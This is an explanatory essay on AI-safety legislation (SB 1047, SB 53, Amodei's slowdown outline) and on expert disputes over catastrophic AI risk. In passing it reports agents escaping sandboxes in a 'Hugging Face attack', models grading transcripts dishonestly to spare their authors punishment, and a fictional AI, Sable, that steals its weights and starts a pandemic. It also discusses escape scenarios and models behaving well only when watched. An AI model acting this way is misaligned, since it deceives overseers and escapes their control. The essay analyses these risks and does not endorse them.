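In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced a bill that turned several of these disagreements into a vote. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, along with costly modified versions of them. In its final form, the bill gave developers five main duties:

1. Before training, they had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down.
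2. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.
3. They had to withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
4. From 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor every year.
5. They had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

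The bill had its own marginal-risk test. A harm didn't count as critical if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Open weights caused the most trouble for the bill. Critics pointed out that no developer could shut down copies on other people's computers, so Wiener limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled. But developers still had to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions wouldn't cause a critical harm. Meta could have been held responsible for what a stranger did with Llama after removing its safeguards. The bill's supporters intended this, because they thought nobody else would be able to prevent such harm.

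Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill, calling it the bare minimum for regulating the technology effectively. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also asked the governor to sign it. Anthropic had asked for changes, and Wiener made many of them. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain.

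| Opponent | Main objection | Position on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | The bill rests on an illusion of existential risk and would damage research | Denies it |
| Ng | Governments should regulate what people do with AI, because general-purpose technology is neither safe nor unsafe | Accepts harmful uses, doubts the catastrophic scenarios |
| Fei-Fei Li, computer scientist at Stanford | The bill would burden universities, small companies and open models | Accepts the need for rules |
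| OpenAI | Congress, not a state, should make rules about national security | Accepts it |
| Gavin Newsom, governor | A threshold based on size and cost misses dangerous small models | Accepts it |

Only LeCun's objection assumes that the catastrophic risk isn't real. Even if someone proved that a model could help kill millions of people, Li could still call this bill a bad response, and OpenAI could still prefer that Congress handle the issue.

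Ng's argument is the most interesting of the five because it would apply at almost any level of risk. He compared AI to an electric motor, which one person puts into a blender and another into a guided bomb. If a government held motor manufacturers responsible for every possible bomb, they would make fewer motors for blenders too. The comparison works for ordinary products, because a regulator can find the company that sells the blender, but it works less well for misuse. A terrorist won't tell a regulator what he is building, so the developer may be the last person the law can reach before the harm happens. A motor is also only a small part of a bomb, whereas a sufficiently capable model might supply most of what an attacker lacks.

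Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, a premise that LeCun denied. But he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and he objected that the bill applied regardless of whether people used a model for anything risky.

Taken at face value, his complaint about small models is an argument for a law that covers more developers, which is the opposite of what most of the bill's opponents wanted. He also noted in the message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may have been thinking of those companies even if his objections to the bill's design were sincere.

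### The narrower laws that followed

Newsom asked Li and other experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended that the state require more openness from developers. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, report on each new advanced model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report safety concerns.

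SB 53 doesn't require a yearly outside audit, and it has no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A company that published a weak safety plan and followed it would comply. The law helps mainly by letting outsiders see how weak the plan is, and by penalising companies that break their own promises.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. It resembles the California law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union had already gone further in August 2025, when it began requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any systemic risks. It exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose such risks.

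Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and Amodei still favoured this approach in January 2026, when he said that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By November he was asking for a law stricter than the one Newsom had vetoed.

### Why Amodei changed his mind about speed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Amodei didn't support it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he complained that some of the loudest voices in 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

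On 12 September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Employees were already warning publicly about AI. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that a few days earlier, a warning by Jacob Coxon that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade had spread widely. Coxon had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

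Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. He believed AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also thought the Hugging Face attack would have been catastrophic if more capable but equally misaligned agents had carried it out. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He didn't show how he arrived at those figures.

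Amodei did not concede that the 2023 letter had been right. He still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of the time couldn't plan, deceive or hack well enough for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. LeCun makes almost the same point with his comparison to the turbojets of 1930, but he thinks current models are the wrong kind of machine to study, while Amodei thinks they are now something like the dangerous one.

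Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous. Companies would use it for research on alignment, for studying what happens inside models, and for better testing and day-to-day security. He proposed that:

1. every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law would otherwise forbid it;
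3. democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that they comply.

The evaluators come first because the other two depend on them. A company that keeps its promise to slow down loses if its rivals secretly break theirs, and outsiders cannot tell how fast a laboratory is moving.

### The replies

Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access. Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

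Musk later narrowed his support considerably. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would help against misuse by customers but wouldn't address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The Hugging Face attack also came mostly from a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

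Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells most of the chips used to train AI, argued against slowing down. "Run as fast as you can," he told a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, where Amodei had repeated his call for slower development. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relays the Guardian's account.

President Donald Trump has played down the wider fears about AI and called for light rules, arguing that China might otherwise catch up. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants the United States to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres. He thinks this would preserve a large enough lead for American companies to use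 some of it to proceed more cautiously. His plan therefore depends on the export controls working, and he also seeks China's cooperation on safety while trying to hold China back.

LeCun dismissed the alarm altogether. He told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what people asked of them, in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. He called Amodei deluded and said that executives who tell the public AI could kill everyone were running the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

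Despite the insults, Amodei and LeCun explain the attack in similar ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that good choices could make the risk very small. LeCun has always said that AI is as safe as its engineers make it. But he also told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which weakens his assurance that engineers will do what safety requires without being forced to.

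### Two proposals on 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an outline for a law. He still considered a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His outline goes beyond SB 53 and, in most respects, beyond SB 1047:

| | SB 1047 (never became law) | SB 53 | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before release | Published for new advanced models | Before release, and for training and use inside the company |
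| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Not required | Compulsory tests by public agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company |
| Power to stop a model | Developer must withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | None | Authorities could block training or use if safeguards lag behind capabilities |
| Limit on AI improving AI | None | None | Wait of 60 to 90 days |

States could pass stricter rules of their own, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for the harm it caused.

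The waiting period is the most novel part. After finishing a highly capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. Its effect depends on how quickly each model leads to the next. If every generation needs the one before it, the number of generations a company could complete in a year would be roughly:

| Time to build each generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
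|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The wait matters little until machines take over most of the work and speed it up. With a 90-day wait, a company that could then build a new generation every 30 days would produce one only every 120 days. However, the rule limits only the number of generations, and each could be a larger advance than the last. A company could also continue its research with the older model during the wait.

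Anthropic plans to try its own 14-day wait, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says could grow longer. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access since mid-October. While preparing for the new model, Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

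A few hours after Amodei's outline appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, though these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing.

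Their proposal is vaguer than Amodei's about who would enforce it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI leaves open how it would be enforced and what role governments would play. It suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that predicts perfectly would have a perplexity of 1.

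A common measure would make limits much easier to write down, but perplexity has serious faults. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a perplexity limit. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from its internal code.

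### Those who want more than a slowdown

Both proposals disappointed people who think the danger calls for a halt. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

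Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, thought Amodei's waiting periods were too short. He said nothing in the outline would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The arithmetic above partly supports his complaint. The complaint is less fair to the fifth principle, which would let authorities block a model outright, though the effect of that power would depend on where they set the thresholds.

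Alek Westover and Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to judging models case by case. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to tell reliably how dangerous a model might become. Official approval could then make companies look safe without making them safe. Their argument challenges the assumption, in the example of the company with a finished model, that a year of testing would reveal the danger. If tests often miss it, waiting to test is less useful, and the choice is closer to either accepting the risk or not building the model.

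### Conviction or commercial interest

The heads of rival companies now say publicly that AI may need to advance more slowly. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in September 2026 it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which calls for shared international standards and common ways to report incidents. People who have asked for such measures since 2023 could reasonably see this as the industry starting to agree with them.

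The best evidence that the companies are sincere is that they have given something up. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors by pausing in September, and that it did so without knowing whether other laboratories had similar standards. Anthropic delayed a model while racing its competitors and has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Amodei was also giving warnings long before Anthropic reached its present size, and in 2024 he gave qualified support to a bill that would have bound the company.

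But the delays are short, and the companies would gain from much of what they propose. When competitors agree to limit what they produce, each avoids an expensive race, which is one reason the law normally forbids such agreements. Strict rules cost a large company less, relative to its income, than a small one. Export controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals, which produce some of the best open-weight models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and a reputation for caution may appeal to investors and customers. Quartz had already read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement".

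Skeptics have financial interests too. LeCun has his own company, Nvidia sells more chips when everyone builds AI faster, and Trump's supporters include AI investors. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, because people can profit from true claims.

A company's lobbying is better evidence of its position than its chief executive's writing, since lobbying is how it tries to change the rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI and the law, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but notes that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill. By his account, industry drafted that bill in October. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Those terms are hard to reconcile with Amodei's outline, which would let states set stricter rules than the federal government and let authorities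 stop a model during training.

Amodei now says that getting his principles into law will be one of his main priorities. He may have the opportunity soon. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have called for a bill. Trump could still veto it. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws in practice. To test this, he has proposed that somebody write the federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

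## Claims that years of debate did not move

By the end of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits that people worried about AI had wanted for years. Skeptics remained unconvinced, and they still dispute several claims that the argument for catastrophe depends on. A large collection of interviews helps show where the two sides disagree.

### What opposing podcast guests disagree about

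Lex Fridman has interviewed many of the disputants on his podcast, usually for two or three hours each. For the September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree*, the business-school researchers Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong analysed 491 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models did most of the work:

1. They summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
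2. They picked out the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises that the guest needed but never stated.
3. They labelled each premise as a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement.

Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their answers and settled on a final version. If a guest said that a superintelligent machine will escape onto the internet, so nobody should build one, the models would record a forecast and add the unstated value judgement that the escape would be bad. Guests left 42.5 percent of their value judgements unstated, but only about 9 percent of their facts.

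The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs (82 percent) as incompatible, meaning that no one could consistently hold both conclusions. The share was 37 percent for AI's effect on jobs and 26 percent for its effect on human relationships, where opponents were more often talking about different things.

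Next, the models searched for conflicting premises. They marked a disagreement as a root if settling the pair's other disagreements wouldn't resolve it.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

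People disagree unusually often about causes and forecasts. If they disagreed equally often about everything they said, the two columns would match. The 2023 forecasters' collaboration, which put opponents in direct contact, also traced their dispute mainly to different expectations about how the world works.

The researchers' main example compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. He likens such control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more while rewriting itself. LeCun expects a countermeasure to follow each new threat. For example, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages from other AI systems, the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

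The models found seven disagreements between the two men, of which three were roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- whether good AI systems could contain the damage done by rogue ones;
- whether the history of countermeasures tells us anything about failures that allow no second chance.

The other four, including whether a turbojet or a perpetual motion machine is the better comparison, all depend on the first root.

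The researchers say that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. That is surely right, but it is an inference, because none of the premises listed for either man is a value judgement. The two men also spoke in separate episodes, so neither could answer the other.

The 82 percent figure describes pairs of conclusions, so it doesn't mean that 82 percent of experts disagree. The thousands of pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions by guests whom Fridman chose. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they compared the arguments with the summaries, not the original interviews. They also didn't check whether the models had correctly identified which conclusions conflict.

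Evidence has hardly narrowed the disputes over five claims in particular. This is puzzling because the claims are about causes and forecasts, and evidence ought to narrow such disputes, even if people can argue forever about values.

### Whether ordinary training produces dangerous goals

Yudkowsky and Soares made their fullest case to the general public in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, provided that somebody builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reconstructs their argument about goals, which runs roughly as follows:

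1. Engineers grow a language model instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can read the model's future behaviour from them, just as parents can't read a child's character from its DNA.
2. Training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things. A chess program that protects its queen wins more games, so successful programs protect their queens.
3. What the system ends up wanting may differ from what training rewarded. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but it produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos.
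4. Keeping humans alive is unlikely to be the best way to satisfy a superintelligence's strange wants.

The fourth step resembles the reasoning behind Russell's coffee robot. Most critics focus on the third step. Kraus points out that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to check its progress or devised clever tests. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests that training a model is more like breeding animals for a purpose, an objection Christiano had raised in 2022.

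The comparison with breeding is better, but it doesn't clearly favour either side. Farmers who bred dogs to herd sheep got roughly the drive they wanted, although some of those dogs also try to herd children. But the farmers could select only for behaviour they saw, so breeding offers little protection against an animal clever enough to behave well whenever somebody is watching.

In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk, Clara Collier argues that training AI on human writing, which is full of human values, may make its goals less alien. Yudkowsky and Soares cite "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, as an example of AI taking an alien shape. Collier answers that jealousy is hardly alien. She adds that developers have since made such behaviour very rare, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote.

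She also notices that Yudkowsky reached his conclusion before he had this argument for it. In 2006 he assumed that people would design AI by hand, but he still expected its values to be alien because he thought rapid self-improvement would warp them. If that is the real danger, it is unclear why so much of the book is about how developers train today's models. But the conclusion isn't false just because its defenders later found a second argument for it.

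One experiment partly supports both sides. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter republished the review, the reviewer disclosed a new result from Anthropic that might count against this objection. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74 percent of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3 percent of the time when told that a good grade would.

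The models seem to have cared more about what happened to the author than about grading honestly, and presumably nobody trained them to do that. This fits the prediction that training produces unintended wants. But wanting to spare someone a punishment is a very human motive, which Collier would expect from a system trained on human writing.

Most evidence from today's systems doesn't separate the two views even this far. Suppose one theory is that training gives AI good goals, and another is that training gives it bad goals that it will act on only once it is strong enough to win. Both theories predict that current models will usually behave well, so more good behaviour would favour neither. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* recommends looking at how trained models behave in situations unlike their training, because this behaviour is much more direct evidence than a comparison with natural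 selection. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such results to carry over to a superintelligence, and Collier agrees that today's fixes may not work on much more capable systems.

### Whether greater intelligence would bring decisive power

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 fighting a modern army. The machine might think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself within minutes and use science that nobody has yet discovered. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable, which gets past its guardrails, steals its own weights and runs an unmonitored copy. It then gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and later improves itself into a superintelligence.

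Narayanan and Kapoor think this argument relies on the wrong concept. In passages that AI Futures Project quotes, they say intelligence has no clear definition across species, let alone a single scale. They would rather ask about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which humans have increased enormously through technology.

The AI Futures Project replies with a joke from a 2017 paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a person. Like intelligence, size is hard to define. It isn't obvious whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human, but everyone knows that a jumbo jet is. Similarly, Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

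This answers the complaint about definitions well, but it doesn't address the point about power. Pilots still decide where a jumbo jet goes even though it is much larger than they are.

Kraus makes the same distinction by going through Sable's story and finding places where people could have stopped it. Better security would make the weights harder to steal. Cheap, fast language models could read a suspicious system's messages and memory around the clock. Inventing new weapons might also take a moderately superhuman machine a long time, because it would have to run experiments. A rough calculation for Sable's six steps shows how much such obstacles could matter:

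| Chance that an attempt works | Attempts possible at each step | Chance of completing all six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 53% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 3 | 45% |

Greater intelligence raises the numbers in the first column, while alert defenders keep those in the second low. In the story, Sable causes a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds it implausible that the defenders would be so inattentive.

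A superintelligence might also face billions of other capable AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares share the *AI 2027* team's worry that such systems might cooperate against people. Kraus replies that alignment might not need to be perfect to prevent that. This part of the dispute therefore depends on the part about training.

More analysis of Sable is unlikely to settle the rest of the dispute. The book tells the story only as an example, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes, so an implausible step in it doesn't refute the general claim. The authors expect a real superintelligence to use strategies that no human can anticipate. If so, critics can never examine the plan that matters, and it is hard to see how anyone could show in advance that this expectation is wrong.

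### Whether people can learn from the first serious failure

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Engineers test a space probe on Earth, but some defects appear only after launch, when nobody can reach the probe to fix them. They think AI presents the same problem, because any system that people can test without risking everyone's lives is too weak to show how a stronger one will behave.

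Collier objects that this assumes a sudden jump from harmless systems to overwhelming ones. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, each system should resemble the last closely enough for the lessons to carry over. She was surprised that the book gives this jump only two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't need such a jump, and she disagrees.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* defends the book by arguing that if people build a weaker AI that tries to take over the world and fails, they learn something useful but still have no experience with one that could succeed. Collier replies that she never claimed gradual progress will definitely save us. She thinks there is a strong argument that it might, and that a book so confident of disaster ought to answer that argument. She suspects the main disagreement is over whether gradual progress gives people more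 than one chance.

By definition, nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so Yampolskiy's premise that such risks allow no second chance is true. LeCun can accept it, but he claims that failures will show up while they are still small. Whether he is right depends on how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one.

Suppose that moving from a harmless system to a dangerous one in a single step would defeat existing safety methods half the time. If engineers instead take ten smaller steps, each with a 5 percent chance of a new failure, and only the tenth system is powerful enough for a failure to be fatal, they can repair whatever goes wrong in the first nine. The risk of a fatal failure then falls from 50 percent to 5 percent.

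Gradual progress makes the first dangerous AI system much safer, but later systems will be dangerous too. If each of ten dangerous generations has a 5 percent risk of a fatal failure, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. People stay safe only if the risk keeps falling with later generations.

Kraus thinks the best reason to expect it to fall is that AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI might help people see problems inside a model, but they say seeing a problem doesn't fix it. They think an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its correct proposals from its wrong ones. Kraus calls the last claim rather bold. He finds it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

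An image from the end of the book, which Transformer's *Book Review* calls haunting, helps explain why neither side concedes. In it, AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes them five times richer than the one before, except the top rung, which kills everyone. Nobody knows how many rungs there are. LeCun can treat each safe rung as evidence that careful climbing works, and Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that every rung before the last would have been safe anyway.

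### What the book's critics accept

Some of the best critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book are worried about AI themselves. Collier says she takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, and Kraus writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. A skeptic can quote them against the claim that doom is nearly certain, but not against the view that AI is dangerous.

According to Collier, other reviewers who share the worry, including Scott Alexander and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book, although they are much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. Collier refused to recommend it because small differences in the argument lead to very different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This limit makes sense if one runaway system could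 end the world and nothing could stop it, but it is much harder to justify if people will have several chances to catch dangerous systems.

The philosopher William MacAskill also reviewed the book critically. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender argues that nobody can be more than 90 percent confident in all the assumptions behind the optimistic view, so racing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill answers that this is neither what the book argues nor what he was disputing. He has a point about the book, but the defender's weaker claim might be enough reason for a government to forbid the race.

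### Whether self-improvement runs away

In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project called recursive self-improvement the key disagreement. The group expected it to begin within two to ten years, and didn't think slow adoption would delay it, since AI companies already use their latest models in their own work.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research means proportionally more progress. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of a decade despite well-known limitations. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time gaining attention in fields that publish more. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. Large numbers of automated researchers might concentrate on popular ideas in the same way.

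They also think the real world limits how fast machines can learn. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself to play chess better than any human within hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software lets a car drive in more places and collect more data. That took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Testing a drug or an economic policy also means experimenting on people, which societies rightly restrict.

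The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research could become conformist, but says nobody has shown why machines must always need so much data. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a machine that learned more efficiently might discover a great deal about society from them. Such a machine still couldn't learn from a conversation what an untested drug does to the liver. But AI research mostly needs computers, not patients, so the need for drug trials is better evidence that AI will change the world slowly than that it will improve itself slowly.

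Either outcome is mathematically possible. Suppose AI's ability doubles in the first year, and each later doubling takes a fixed percentage more or less time than the one before:

| Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 7.7 months | 4.5 years |
| No change | 12 months | 10 years |
| 20% slower | 17.3 months | 26 years |

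In the first row, the doublings become so short that ability would grow without limit within five years if nothing else intervened. In the last row, AI still helps to build better AI, but the difficulty of finding each new advance grows faster than the help does.

The rows look very different by the third doubling, so people could in principle find out early which one they are in, but there is no agreed unit for measuring AI's ability. Companies have also been spending more on chips and researchers, so faster progress wouldn't prove that AI was causing the speed-up. Even if Amodei is right that the speed-up has begun, Narayanan and Kapoor could still expect a bottleneck later.

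### Whether theory counts as evidence

Andreessen objects to the whole method of argument, complaining that the case for catastrophe is unfalsifiable. He added in his conversation with Fridman that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. *Why They Disagree* compares this with Yudkowsky's account of how an AI might escape. In that account, developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, so a system that understood its situation and could find security flaws might reach other machines, improve itself there and leave a decoy behind. The paper concludes that the two men disagree partly about the future and partly about what kind of claim can count as evidence, and acknowledges that its five labels don't include a separate one for the second kind of dispute.

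Some parts of Yudkowsky's account are testable. Evaluators can check whether a model finds security flaws or deceives its operators, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did escape their sandboxes. The last part, in which the system kills everyone, can't have a precedent, because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who insists on a precedent will therefore never accept a warning of extinction, even a correct one.

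*Big bang, low bar* argues for taking such warnings seriously and disputes newspaper and journal articles that dismiss AI risk, including one in the Washington Post that called it "a purely hypothetical risk". A severe enough harm can deserve attention even at a low probability, as in the earlier calculation of expected deaths. This justifies investigating the danger, but not any particular estimate of it. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying because of AI, but no theory without precedent can support that much precision.

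Collier's objection is more damaging than Andreessen's, because it doesn't rule out theory altogether. She finds Yudkowsky and Soares's argument "selectively permeable to evidence". In her view, they mention facts about current AI when these support them and otherwise fall back on pure reasoning. They could answer her by naming something they might observe in the next few years that would make them less worried.

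The two sides also start from opposite assumptions about who is making the extraordinary claim. Andreessen thinks it is anyone who says a machine will kill everyone. Someone on Yudkowsky's side could say it is anyone who expects humans to succeed, on the first attempt, in keeping control of something far more intelligent than themselves. Experiments can test predictions, but they can't settle which side has the burden of proof while the evidence is missing.

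### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Ng made a similar complaint on Fridman's podcast, saying that debates about aligning superintelligent machines distract people from problems such as job losses. Others worry more about biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. Some critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it distracts from harm their products already do.

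This claim, unlike the five above, concerns how people behave now, so researchers can test it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five news headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

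The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they saw.

In the second experiment, however, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough that a few would usually look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They found no such drop in the third experiment, which was the largest.

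This is good evidence against the idea that fear of one danger reduces people's concern about another. But five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the participants weren't legislators or funders. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

When critics such as Ng call extinction risk a distraction, they can also mean that it takes up legislatures' limited time and foundations' limited budgets, whatever the public worries about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction changes funding, expertise and regulation. California's legislature spent months of 2024 on SB 1047, and nobody knows whether it would otherwise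 have spent that time on biased algorithms or on something unrelated to AI.

Researchers could look for an effect on institutions by checking whether grants and laws aimed at present harms grew more slowly after extinction became a prominent topic in 2023. They would have to account for the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier, which had drawn more attention to every kind of AI risk.
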